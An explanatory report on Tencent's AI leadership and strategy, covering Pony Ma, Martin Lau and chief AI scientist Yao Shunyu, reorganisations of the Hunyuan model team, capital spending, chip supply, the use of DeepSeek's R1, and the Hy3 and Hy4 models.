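# Tencent's AI leadership: Pony Ma, Martin Lau and the Hunyuan model team

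## Who runs AI at Tencent

Tencent is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen. It owns Weixin, the messaging, payment and services app whose international version is WeChat, and is one of the world's largest video game publishers. It also builds a family of AI models named Hunyuan (Hy for short in recent versions) and runs Yuanbao, a general AI assistant for consumers. Ma Huateng, known in English as Pony Ma, founded the company with four partners in 1998 and is still its chairman and chief executive. Lau Chi Ping, or Martin Lau, joined from Goldman Sachs in 2005 and has been president since 2006. According to Tencent's annual reports, Ma has overall responsibility for strategy and management, and Lau runs the business day to day. Both belong to the top management group, the executive office (*zongban*). In practice, Ma makes the final decisions among the managers on AI strategy and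 spending, and the company's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, reports to Lau.

Below them, Tencent is split into large divisions, two of which matter for AI. The Technology and Engineering Group, led by Lu Shan, who joined Tencent in 2000, has housed the shared infrastructure and much of the model research. The Cloud and Smart Industries Group, led by Dowson Tong (Tang Daosheng), a former Oracle engineer who joined in 2005, runs cloud services and several AI products.

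### The laboratories

Tencent set up its AI Lab in Shenzhen in April 2016 under vice president Yao Xing. Zhang Tong, a machine-learning researcher from the search company Baidu, became its first director in 2017 and left in 2019 to teach in Hong Kong. Zhang Zhengyou then ran the lab for about five years. Yu Dong, a speech-recognition specialist from Microsoft, headed its Seattle branch and rose to deputy director.

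The lab did basic research in computer vision, speech, language and machine learning, and had to be useful to the rest of the company. The Heart of Machines' *Tencent AI Lab revoked, some personnel merged into mixed elements* (2026), an account from the week the lab closed, lists its applied work under games, digital humans, content and social products, and reports that more than a hundred Tencent products used its technology. Its best-known system, Juewu, learned to play the team battle game *Honor of Kings* better than human professionals. Other groups worked on medical imaging and predicting protein structures.

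Zhang Zhengyou headed Robotics X, which was founded in 2018. He had spent two decades at Microsoft, and engineers know him for a method of calibrating a camera from a few pictures of a flat pattern. He also directed AI Lab until June 2024, when Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice president with a background in data platforms, took it over and Zhang kept Robotics X.

The two labs fared very differently after that. Yu Dong's departure was reported at the end of 2025. Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs* (2025) cited unnamed sources at second hand, and Tencent gave no official response. Tencent disbanded AI Lab in an internal notice on 20 March 2026. According to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026), only the university collaboration centre survived, some staff moved to the Hunyuan team under Yao Shunyu, and Jiang Jie stopped overseeing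 the lab. GMT8 Press' *Tencent revokes AI Lab* (2026) adds that Jiang kept his other posts.

Robotics X still exists. In July 2026 Tencent (2026) presented a set of models for robots at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, one for perception, one for reasoning, and one that joins vision and language to physical movement. Zhang introduced them as director of both Robotics X and Futian Lab, a provincial laboratory that Tencent runs with the research institute IDEA and that opened in November 2024. 凤凰网's *前优必选联席CTO廖洪涛入职腾讯* (2026) reported in October that Liao Hongtao, who had been in charge of the operating system at the robot maker UBTech, had joined Futian Lab to lead its robotics research. It also repeated Zhang's earlier statement that Tencent would rather supply the platform and the "brain" than build robot hardware. Zhang is Tencent's Chief Scientist. Yao, who runs Hunyuan, is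 its chief AI scientist, though press reports sometimes drop the "AI".

### Hunyuan under the engineers

Tencent launched Hunyuan in September 2023. The Technology and Engineering Group developed the model, so the line of command ran from Jiang Jie, who presented it to the public, through Lu Shan, the division's president, to Ma and Lau. AI Lab contributed researchers. The same division released Yuanbao, the assistant built on the model, in May 2024.

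In early 2025 Tencent moved its Yuanbao assistant to Tong's Cloud and Smart Industries Group, which already sold and ran software products such as Tencent Meeting. Yuanbao and the model behind it now had different bosses, who could escalate a dispute over priorities only to Ma and Lau.

A few months later the company also split model research into two departments, one for large language models, which work with text, and one for multimodal models, which also handle images, video and sound. The business school IMD dates the split to May 2025, while Chinese reports date it to April. Bo Liefeng, a computer-vision researcher who had worked on Amazon's cashierless shops and then led a vision team at Alibaba, joined Hunyuan that July and took charge of the multimodal side.

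### The hire of Yao Shunyu

Ma has since admitted that Tencent was slow in these years, and the company responded by recruiting from outside. Yao Shunyu was born in Hefei in 1998 and studied computer science at Tsinghua University in the selective "Yao Class", named after the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. He went to Princeton in 2019 for a doctorate, planning to work on computer vision, but switched to language and reinforcement learning.

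His reputation rests largely on ReAct, a method he published with colleagues at Princeton and Google in 2022. When a language model uses tools to complete a task, it chooses an action at each step, such as a search query or a click, based on its context, the record of everything it has seen and done so far. The environment returns an observation, which joins the context, and the model chooses again. ReAct adds another option, which is to write a "thought" in ordinary language. A thought doesn't affect the environment, but it joins the context and shapes the model's next choice. The model can use thoughts to write down a plan, notice that a search failed, or work out what to look up next.

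In the paper's tests, ReAct helped most on tasks that needed many actions. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best ReAct run succeeded 34 percentage points more often than an agent trained on expert demonstrations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct alone did slightly worse than reasoning without tools, and a combination of the two did best. The term "AI agent" now commonly means a system that uses tools to work through a task in several steps, and the loop of reasoning and acting is one of the standard ways to build one. Yao then worked on two agent products at OpenAI: Operator, which uses a web browser, and Deep Research.

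Tencent's recruiters first noticed Yao at an academic conference in 2024 and kept in touch for over a year, according to *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (零态LT, 2026), an admiring column that is the fullest account of his time at the company. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tencent had hired him, citing people who asked for anonymity because the hire had not been announced. According to Dataconomy's account of the report, he would work from the Shenzhen headquarters on bringing AI into Tencent's services. Tencent publicly dismissed as a rumour the version circulating in China, in which Yao had joined for more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

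That denial covered both the job and the pay, but three months later Tencent announced his appointment. According to the column, he formally started in December, but the technology reporter 李 (2026) writes in *姚顺雨，完成腾讯混元组织大一统* that he quietly joined in September. Bloomberg's story was right in substance either way, and if the September date is right, Tencent's denial can have been correct only about the pay.

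The announcement came on 17 December 2025, together with another reorganisation. Tencent created three departments, whose tasks 李, in *架构重组、引入OpenAI顶尖人才 腾讯的AI战略要变了?*, set out for the news site Huanqiu:

- AI Infra builds the systems on which Tencent trains models across many chips and then runs them.
- AI Data prepares the training data and also the evaluations.
- The Data Computing Platform department joins the company's big-data and machine-learning platforms.

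As chief AI scientist, Yao belongs to the CEO and President Office, outside the divisions, and reports to Lau. As head of AI Infra and the language-model department, he reported to Lu Shan, like any other department head in the Technology and Engineering Group. Reporting to Lau gives him access to the president on questions of direction, but the engineers and their machines stayed in Lu's division. AI Data and the Data Computing Platform went to Liu Yuhong and Chen Peng, who both reported to Jiang Jie. At the end of 2025, Yao ran the language models and the infrastructure, but not the data or the work on images and video.

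(There is a second AI researcher called Yao Shunyu. He trained as a physicist, also at Tsinghua, worked at Anthropic and moved to Google DeepMind in 2025. The last character of the name differs in Chinese, 雨 for the Tencent scientist and 宇 for the other, but the two are identical in Latin letters.)

### One department, one head

Over the next nine months, Yao gained most of what he still lacked. In March 2026 Tencent hired several people from Seed, the AI research team of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and had them report directly to him. One of them, Xiao Xuefeng, became his assistant director at AI Infra, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent has recruited several key employees from ByteDance Seed* (2026). The notice that closed AI Lab the same month also said that Bo Liefeng, the head of the multimodal department, would now report to Lu Shan. For a short while, Yao and Bo ran parallel departments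 under Lu.

Yao also influenced products outside his own division. 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, credits him with getting the Hunyuan and Yuanbao teams to design the model and assistant together, and with discarding training data that didn't help the model. Tong, who runs Yuanbao, said much the same at a press meeting in June, when journalists asked why Tencent had chosen Yao. He said that much of the earlier data had been of poor quality and that Yao had brought "significant value to Yuanbao and Hunyuan" (GMT8 Press, 2026). Tong was unlikely to criticise a colleague in front of reporters, but his remark about the data is easier to believe because it admits a fault in the company's own earlier work.

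According to the column by 零态LT, Yao found that the old team had mixed test questions into the training data to climb the public rankings. He then asked Lau to have the executive office ignore such rankings for at least a year after the new model's release, and Lau agreed. The Hunyuan team also reportedly dropped its mid-year appraisals to make room for longer research. The account has no named witness. If it is accurate, it shows why the direct line to Lau matters, because a department head under Lu Shan could not easily have told top management to ignore the rankings.

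On 23 July Tencent merged the language and multimodal departments into a Foundation Model Department, which put Yao in charge of text, images, video, speech and 3D generation. *腾讯再调内部AI架构* (黄, 2026) reported that the stated purpose was to make development more efficient and to see how far models that handle every kind of input and output can go. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) gave another reason: Tencent had yet to stand out in multimodal AI.

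In August, Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* reported more bluntly that Hunyuan had released no new multimodal model since its image generator in September 2025 and video generator in November 2025. The video model could not produce matching sound in one pass, and lip movements did not fit the speech, while ByteDance, Alibaba and the video service Kling had all made progress on sound. The claim that nothing new had appeared holds for image and video generation but is too sweeping for multimodal models as a whole. Tencent published a model for generating 3D worlds in April 2026, and the July robot models also work with images.

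The merger left Bo without a department. His eventual successor, Yonglong Tian (Tian Yonglong), was already at Tencent. Tian studied at Tsinghua and took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He worked on computer vision at Google Research from late 2022, moved to Google DeepMind in May 2024 and then to OpenAI, where he and Yao were colleagues. On 8 July a Tencent representative confirmed that Tian had joined the language-model department to work on models that combine vision and language. Zhong Zhao, who headed the algorithms for generating images and video from text, left Tencent around the same time, and Hu Han, head of multimodal understanding, has reportedly resigned. KrASIA's *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* (2026) names Tian as Hu's successor. Hu's job was smaller than Bo's. He led research on how models interpret images,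 in a group that already reported to Yao.

The evidence for Tian's promotion to the larger job comes from press reports. In August a single source told Yicai that he might become the de facto head of multimodal work. On 9 September the Shanghai news site The Paper wrote that he had joined the CEO and President Office as head of Hunyuan's multimodal work, reporting to Yao (reprinted in 东方财富网's *腾讯混元团队更迭*, 2026). TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reported the same news, citing another Chinese outlet. The details agree, but neither story quotes the company. Bo became head of operations for the merged department, and in early November DoNews' *原混元多模态负责人薄列峰将离职* reported that he was leaving Tencent.

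Yao also took over the AI Data department in September 2026, according to 零态LT, though this is the least well documented addition to his portfolio. The department had been under Jiang Jie, who began losing ground to Yao in AI research when AI Lab closed. The change would continue that shift, less than a year after Yao arrived. AI Data builds Tencent's evaluations as well as its training sets, so Yao would be responsible for the models and also control the internal tests they have to pass.

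Yao still held his position when he and the Hunyuan team answered questions on Reddit on 21 November, after the release of the Hy4 model, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. The table lists positions as of December 2026. "Confirmed" means that Tencent itself has announced the position or used the title; the other entries come from the press.

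| Person | Post | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pony Ma | Chairman and chief executive | Confirmed |
| Martin Lau | President | Confirmed |
| Yao Shunyu | Chief AI scientist, reporting to Lau | Confirmed, December 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | Head of AI Infra, reporting to Lu Shan | Confirmed, December 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | Head of the Foundation Model Department | Confirmed, July 2026 |
| Yao Shunyu | Head of AI Data | Reported only |
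| Yonglong Tian | Head of Hunyuan's multimodal work, reporting to Yao | Reported only; Tencent confirmed his hiring |
| Bo Liefeng | Head of operations, Foundation Model Department; leaving | Reported only |
| Lu Shan | President, Technology and Engineering Group | Confirmed |
| Jiang Jie | Vice president; no longer in charge of AI Lab | Vice presidency confirmed; loss of the lab reported from an internal notice |
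| Dowson Tong | Chief executive, Cloud and Smart Industries Group, which runs Yuanbao | Confirmed |
| Zhang Zhengyou | Chief Scientist; director of Robotics X and Futian Lab | Confirmed, July 2026 |

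## Pony Ma and Martin Lau on when to move and how much to spend

### The case for patience

Ma set out his early position at Tencent's shareholder meeting in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared and four months before Tencent launched Hunyuan. He said he had first seen AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity for the internet industry, but now thought it came once in several hundred years, like the industrial revolution that electricity brought. Ma saw this as a reason not to hurry, since showing the light bulb a month earlier would matter little over such a long period. He said Tencent was working hard on the technology but would not release unfinished work, and he suspected that some companies were rushing to lift their share prices. He thought the important thing was to get the algorithms, computing power and data right, and then to find good uses for them.

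Tencent had usually competed this way. TMTPost's *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield* cites the investor Zhu Xiaohu, who said that for twenty years Tencent had let others spend money finding out what works, then overtaken them with better products and its huge user base. TMTPost adds the defensive reason that a clumsy AI feature could annoy many of Weixin's more than one billion monthly users.

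Lau made the commercial argument on the March 2026 earnings call, which Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2026) gives in machine translation. He said that when generative AI arrived, Tencent first used it to strengthen its existing businesses, which would put the company in a better position to invest in new ones. As evidence, he cited 2025 revenue growth of 22% in games, against 7% for the industry worldwide, and 19% in advertising, against 14% for the Chinese market. Management also argued that no single model would dominate. Different models would be good at different things, and Tencent's advantage lay in reaching users through its social, gaming and content services. On this view, Tencent needs a good model, but not the best one, to profit from AI.

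The growth figures are weaker evidence than they look. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) credits AI with better ad targeting, but also credits heavier use of Weixin's video service, a modest increase in the number of ads and a hit game, *Delta Force*. Lau's argument also depends on the premise that AI cannot easily displace what Tencent already sells. If that is right, Tencent loses little by waiting. He defended the premise at length on the call, saying that people use Weixin to reach other people, players want human opponents, and payment services need licences that are hard to obtain.

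### The case that Tencent waited too long

TMTPost argues that the late-mover strategy suits markets where the product decides the outcome, because a latecomer can copy the product and improve it. AI models are different because a company needs chips, data and researchers long before it knows what the models will earn, and early leaders attract users and money that make their next models better still. Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, was well behind in mid-December 2025, when the research firm QuestMobile counted 21 million weekly users for it, 82 million for DeepSeek and 155 million for ByteDance's Doubao.

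These numbers show that Tencent trailed, but they don't show that it trailed because it started late. TMTPost also notes that Alibaba's Qianwen assistant, a much newer product, was quickly catching up with Yuanbao. If a newcomer could do that at the end of 2025, the market was still open to latecomers, and Yuanbao must have had problems other than a late start.

Ma accepted part of the criticism. At a staff meeting on 26 January 2026, he said that Tencent had "moved too slowly" and that its AI infrastructure was a weak spot. He called AI the only Tencent business that currently deserved heavy investment. Tencent put 1 billion yuan into cash gifts for Yuanbao users over the Spring Festival. At the shareholder meeting in May, he compared Tencent's position in AI to a boat that turned out to be leaking. But according to TMTPost, he still described the company's style as steady and at its own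 pace, and he had doubts about Alibaba's bundling of AI services because users may not want the whole package.

### Capital expenditure by quarter

Tencent's capital expenditure shows how far its spending matched these statements. Most of it goes on servers, chips and data centres, but it also includes land, offices and intellectual property. The table uses figures from the annual results, the second-quarter release from Tencent (2026) and the third-quarter filing. The figure for the first quarter of 2025 is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

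| Quarter | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 36.6 | 21% |
| Q1 2025 | 27.5 | 15% |
| Q2 2025 | 19.1 | 10% |
| Q3 2025 | 13.0 | 7% |
| Q4 2025 | 19.6 | 10% |
| Q1 2026 | 31.9 | 16% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.8 | 26% |
| Q3 2026 | 81.4 | 39% |

Tencent spent heavily at the end of 2024, a year in which Ma's public remarks on AI were still cautious. By the autumn of 2025, the year he later called a big one for AI, it had cut its quarterly spending by almost two thirds. But spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176% higher than a year earlier and brought the half-year total to 84.72 billion yuan, more than in the whole of 2025. In the third quarter alone, Tencent again spent more than in all of 2025. Forecasters had expected 55.4 billion yuan for that quarter, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

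### Chips and the shortfall of 2025

In March 2025, Lau told reporters that capital expenditure would rise to the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, according to RTÉ. Fortune (2025) gives the same guidance. Instead, the share fell from 12% in 2024 to 10.5% in 2025, although the amount in yuan rose by 3%.

Lau was relaxed about chips at first. In April 2025, the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. On Tencent's earnings call the next month, Lau said the company had a strong stockpile of high-end chips. Tencent gave priority to uses that earned money immediately, such as advertising and content recommendation, followed by training models. He argued that training needed fewer chips than American companies assumed, so the stockpile should last for several more generations of models. For inference, which means running finished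 models for users, Tencent could write more efficient software, use smaller models and buy chips available in China.

By November the supply had become a constraint, though Lau did not describe it as one on Tencent's own models. In the call transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025), he says that Tencent has enough GPUs for its internal needs and that the limits fall on what it can rent to cloud customers. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that spending for the year would miss the guidance. An analyst asked whether this reflected the supply of AI chips, a change of strategy or lower expectations of demand. Lau answered that it was the chip supply and that the strategy had not changed. (The transcript puts the original guidance at a "low single-digit" percentage, evidently a mistranslation of "low teens".)

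A worked example shows how a shortage can open such a gap. Suppose "low teens" meant 13%, which would put the plan at 97.7 billion yuan on Tencent's 2025 revenue of 751.8 billion. Suppose also that Tencent set aside 60% of this, or 58.6 billion, for AI servers and the remaining 39.1 billion for everything else. Servers that Tencent has ordered but suppliers cannot ship add nothing to capital expenditure. If suppliers delivered only 40.1 billion yuan of AI servers, a little over two thirds of the order, the total would fall to 79.2 billion, which is what Tencent reported. The other 18.5 billion would count in 2026 if the servers arrived then, even if Tencent approved no new purchases.

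The 60% is an assumption, and the size of the gap depends on what Lau meant. At 11%, the plan would have been 82.7 billion yuan and the shortfall only 3.5 billion. The accounts alone cannot confirm his explanation, because a company that had quietly cancelled the same orders would report the same total.

Other evidence partly supports it. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported that chip supply limited Tencent's cloud growth in mainland China, where it was turning away revenue. But Alibaba, under the same export controls, reported about 31.5 billion yuan of capital expenditure for the quarter in which Tencent spent 13 billion. Lau's remark that Tencent had enough GPUs for internal use also suggests that he felt no great need for more. The shortage was probably real, and Tencent probably did less than it could have to get around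 it. Two months later, Ma told staff that infrastructure was a weak spot.

### The bill for 2026

In March 2026 Lau and his colleagues changed course on spending and chips. Tencent's new AI products, chiefly Hunyuan and Yuanbao, had cost 18 billion yuan in 2025, including 7 billion in the last quarter, according to KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook*. Management promised to at least double the annual spending in 2026 and signalled that Tencent would probably buy back fewer shares. The chief financial officer warned that profit might grow more slowly than revenue.

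Tencent had almost reversed its priorities for chips since the previous May. Training and running Hunyuan and the new products now came first. Tencent would lease computing power, buy high-end GPUs and use Chinese chips. It did not plan to put much effort into designing its own, because training needed the best chips it could get and several suppliers in China already competed to sell chips for inference.

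Tencent will almost certainly keep the promise to double spending. Its accounts now give operating profit with and without the new AI products, which also include the office agent WorkBuddy, the coding tool CodeBuddy and Xiaowei, the assistant inside Weixin. These products reduced operating profit by 10.5 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 15.2 billion in the third. Those figures are net of any revenue the products earned, so Tencent spent at least 25.7 billion yuan on them in two quarters, against a target of 36 billion for the year.

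Tencent's research and development spending also rose. It spent a record 85.75 billion yuan in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent's research and development investment reached a record high* (2026), and 82.2 billion in just the first nine months of 2026. Third-quarter operating profit, adjusted for one-off and non-cash items, fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan, but would have risen 8% without the new AI products.

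Tencent's capital expenditure figures understate how much cash it is paying out because they leave out prepayments for computing power, which it counts under operating cash flow. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates that these prepayments came to 86 billion yuan in the third quarter. Tencent paid another 65.1 billion for capital expenditure that quarter, and together they came to nearly three quarters of its revenue. Its cash and deposits exceeded its borrowings and notes by 146.9 billion yuan at the end of March, but fell short of them by 13.7 billion at the end of September.

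On the results call on 18 November, Mitchell said that the prepayments had been abnormally high and would now decline. Cash spending on infrastructure would stay near its peak through 2027 and then start to fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Lau expected the company's finances to improve markedly from 2028. He said that Tencent could keep using the data centres it was building to train new models, that equipment prices would drop substantially, and that better software would let the same machines do more work each year. His forecast holds only if later models do not need much more computing power than the current ones. If rivals keep building larger clusters, Tencent may have to do the same, whatever chips cost at the time.

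New American restrictions had worsened the supply problem by then. The day before the call, Caixin reported that the United States had limited GPU exports to Southeast Asia and Brazil, cutting off Chinese companies that rented computing power there. Lau called the restrictions an obstacle for every Chinese developer and said that Tencent's next model might take longer to release. He was more confident about inference, which he thought Chinese chips could fully support, and he expected all Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips eventually. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reported that Mitchell had seen no harm to the cloud business so far. Mitchell also said that Chinese chips already run Hy4 flash, Tencent's cheaper model, efficiently, which gives some support to Lau's optimism about inference. On training, Lau said only that he expected domestic suppliers to catch up.

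### LinkTime 2026

A week before those results, Ma and the executive office spoke to all staff at LinkTime, the company's anniversary talk. There are two main versions of what they said. On 12 November, the outlet YOUNG财经 published a transcript that was circulating online and attributed the remarks to Ma. Four days later, Tencent published its own notes, which ifeng's *腾讯28周年司庆讲话全文* (2026) reproduces. The notes rarely name a speaker, so it is usually safer to attribute them to the executive office than to Ma.

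In both versions, Ma compares Tencent's established businesses to an army that must learn to fight at sea. He says half the people should defend the existing business and use AI to do it more efficiently, while the other half fight new battles. In the leaked version, he offers the split as an example and says he is painting a picture to help staff understand. The official notes omit "for example" and present the split as a plan. Neither version sets a quota for each department.

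In the leaked transcript, Ma says that Tencent is now running its first business that needs many physical assets, so its finances and organisation have to change. He also admits that it is "a bit late" to prepare. A Securities Times report attributes the same remarks to Ma, but in such similar words that it may come from the same leak. Tencent's accounts support his point about assets. Its property and equipment, which includes servers, grew from 80 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 199 billion in June 2026.

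The image of two halves led to a rumour among staff and outsiders that Tencent would lay off 50% of its workforce. Zhang Jun, the public relations director, called this "a complete misunderstanding and rumor", according to Yicai Global's *Companies Must Embrace AI or Risk Being Left Behind, Tencent Execs Say* (2026). Both texts support the denial. The leaked one says the aim is to move faster with the existing workforce, and the official one contrasts the present changes with the cost cuts of a few years ago.

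Managers have more reason to worry. The official notes call for small teams and fewer layers, and say Tencent may need fewer management posts in future. They also criticise those who merely pass messages along while guarding their territory. The denial of mass layoffs does not rule out cutting these posts.

In the notes, the executive office also explained why it was spending so much when prices were high. It conceded that prices had soared because every company was investing at once, but said a company that held back now might never get another chance to take part. It promised returns, either from new AI products or from existing businesses that AI improves, without giving an amount or a date. It also warned that businesses that look secure are not. That warning is hard to reconcile with the resilience Lau had described to investors in March, and it removes much of the reason for waiting.

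### Patience or delay

In 2023, Ma justified waiting by the need to get algorithms, computing power and data right. Less than three years later, he named infrastructure as a weak spot, and Tong has admitted that much of the old training data was poor. Tencent did not use the time for the purpose Ma had given, so by his own standard "delay" is the better word for its work on models and infrastructure.

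Patience describes the products better. Tencent released WorkBuddy long after the first AI agents appeared, and says that within eight months it was processing more text than any other AI product in China. Lau put its annualized revenue at more than $500 million in November. If WorkBuddy stays ahead after ByteDance and Alibaba have had time to respond, Zhu's account of Tencent as a company that starts behind and wins will be true of AI too.

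The timing of the chip purchases is harder to judge. Tencent bought least in 2025 and most in 2026, when by its own account prices were very high, whereas a patient buyer waits for prices to fall. This was bad luck if suppliers had no more chips to sell it in 2025, but a costly mistake if it turned down chips it could have bought. Tencent's order records would show which, but they are not public. The release date of its next model will offer a clue. Its Chinese rivals face the same export limits, so if their new models arrive on time and Tencent's does not, the most likely reason is that they secured their computing power earlier.

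## Tencent's own models or DeepSeek's

### Running a rival's model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on many maths and coding tests, and DeepSeek published the model's weights under a licence that let anyone use them commercially for free. DeepSeek's app soon attracted more people than its servers could handle. Tencent had enough servers to run R1 reliably, but few people used its assistant, Yuanbao.

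Tencent added R1 to Yuanbao on 13 February. Users could switch between Hunyuan and DeepSeek inside the app, and both models could draw on web pages and articles from Weixin's public accounts. A few days later, Tencent confirmed that it was testing R1 in Weixin's search with some users. Soon afterwards, it added its own reasoning model, Hunyuan T1, to Yuanbao.

On 3 March Yuanbao overtook DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's chart of free downloads in China. Tencent told investors that month that Yuanbao's daily users had grown twentyfold between February and March. That is the company's own figure, and the growth started from a small base. Tencent also advertised Yuanbao heavily in those weeks, so R1 accounts for only part of the rise. Despite its lead in downloads in March, Yuanbao had far fewer users than DeepSeek's app in December.

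In the annual results that March, Ma presented fast product innovation and deep model research as separate aims and said Tencent had reorganised its AI teams to pursue both. Lau and his colleagues described a multi-model strategy, in which Tencent would offer good outside models and keep training Hunyuan. This policy fits Tong's general approach to products, which, as he later told Yao, starts from what users need and how to solve their problem.

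Tencent's assistant was weak, so using the best available model made sense. The company could offer R1 within weeks without paying DeepSeek, and could learn how people used a good assistant while its researchers improved Hunyuan. Tencent ran the model on its own machines, so DeepSeek could not switch it off or see what users typed.

But every competitor could do the same, and Baidu announced that it would add R1 to its search engine in the same week as Weixin's test. Tencent also had no say in what DeepSeek built next, when it would appear, or whether the weights would be free. It could not choose the model's size, which largely determines the cost of each answer. DeepSeek had no reason to fix faults that Yuanbao's users kept running into. Tencent could retrain the open weights itself, but it would still be starting from whatever DeepSeek had released.

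### Yao's rebuilding of Hunyuan

Yao explained his approach on 5 June 2026, in a conversation with Tong at Tencent's cloud conference in Beijing. He said there was no secret to Hy3 preview, the first model made under him. Wallstreetcn quotes him as saying that building large models is "trivial" to some extent. In his view, a company has to get the infrastructure and data right, and the algorithms are comparatively simple. In February, the Hunyuan team had rebuilt its systems for pre-training, in which a model learns from bulk text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it did. The team had also thrown out much of the old training data.

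He called his work with product teams co-design. According to a transcript of the conversation, pre-training doesn't depend on any particular product, because better general ability helps all of them. Products matter in post-training, where the team has to decide what counts as a good answer. Yao said that Chinese developers tended to chase leaderboard scores, and that he preferred tests built from real use. Benchmark questions are usually long and precise, while real users type a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. Tong remembered that early versions of Yuanbao had trouble following instructions over several turns of conversation, a problem that benchmarks had not prepared them for.

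Hunyuan therefore releases a preview of each model, collects complaints, and fixes the faults in the final version. Yao said this exposes basic faults that don't show up on any leaderboard. He also argued that skills carry over between products. A coding agent needs to converse, search, reason and follow instructions, so the chat and search skills Hunyuan developed with Yuanbao also help WorkBuddy and ima, Tencent's note-taking app.

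This is a good argument for controlling post-training, but a weaker one for building a model from scratch, since Tencent could have used the same feedback to retrain R1. Training its own base model lets it choose the model's size and design, which matters more to a company short of chips.

Tong then brought up the criticism that Tencent is slow in AI. Yao replied that its models and products had taken many detours, which he thought normal for anyone doing something for the first time. He said it mattered more to be honest about faults, respond to feedback and stay patient. Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, quotes Yao as saying that the "second half of the race" was just starting and drawing a comparison with personal computers in the 1970s. Yao also said that a future in which ChatGPT and Claude Code were the only super apps "would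 be a very bleak world".

Yao more or less accepted that Tencent had been slow in AI but disputed that it was too late. Tong replied that a company with so many businesses moves at different speeds, according to 信報財經新聞's *被指AI做慢了 騰訊:業務線快慢不一 下半場主攻3方向*. He admitted to failures but said Tencent had reacted quickly to the early-2026 craze for "lobsters", a nickname for AI agents that operate a user's computer.

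### From Hy3 to Hy4

Hunyuan's recent models are mixtures of experts. An ordinary model uses all its parameters to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A mixture of experts divides most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters.

In Hy4 preview, for example, 77 of the 78 layers have 256 experts each, and the router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert in each of these layers processes every token. Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, the model's technical page, lists 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 6%, are active for any one token. The model needs memory for all 770 billion because the router may pick any expert, but the amount of calculation per token depends largely on the active parameters.

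| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 128,000 |
| Hy3 preview | 23 April 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy3 | 6 July 2026 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | about 1 million |
| Hy4 | 4 November 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | about 1 million |

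Hy3 preview was smaller than the previous Hunyuan model, which had 400 billion parameters according to Chow in *Tencent releases Hy3-preview, its first AI model*. In Tencent's own tests, the pre-trained base version of Hy3 preview scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on 16 of 20 tests, with little more than half as many active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which was 16 months old by then, was the base for R1, the DeepSeek model Tencent had used in 2025.

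Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, gave Hy3 preview 41.9 on its intelligence index, well above the median of 28 for open-weight models of similar size, according to Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* (2026). Tencent reported that invented facts had fallen by more than half in the final Hy3, in tests based on real usage logs. According to Artificial Analysis' *Hy3*, the model's input cost $0.14 per million tokens, against a median of $0.43 for comparable models, but its answers took 47.8 seconds to begin, against 19.6.

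Tencent more than doubled the size of the model for Hy4 preview. In a blind test run by Tencent, 163 of the company's own experts compared answers to 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99 out of 4, ahead of two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 (2.94) and GLM-5.3 (2.92). These leads are too small to be strong evidence that Hy4 preview is better. Against GLM-5.3, it won 95 tasks, lost 82 and tied 26. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur more than a third of the time. Against Kimi K3, it won 104 tasks and lost 83, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

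Hy4 added the ability to interpret images and operate a computer through its screen. Tencent had 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from other institutions, test it on 579 tasks. Tencent reports scores of 3.04 for Hy4, 2.97 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 2.68 for both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

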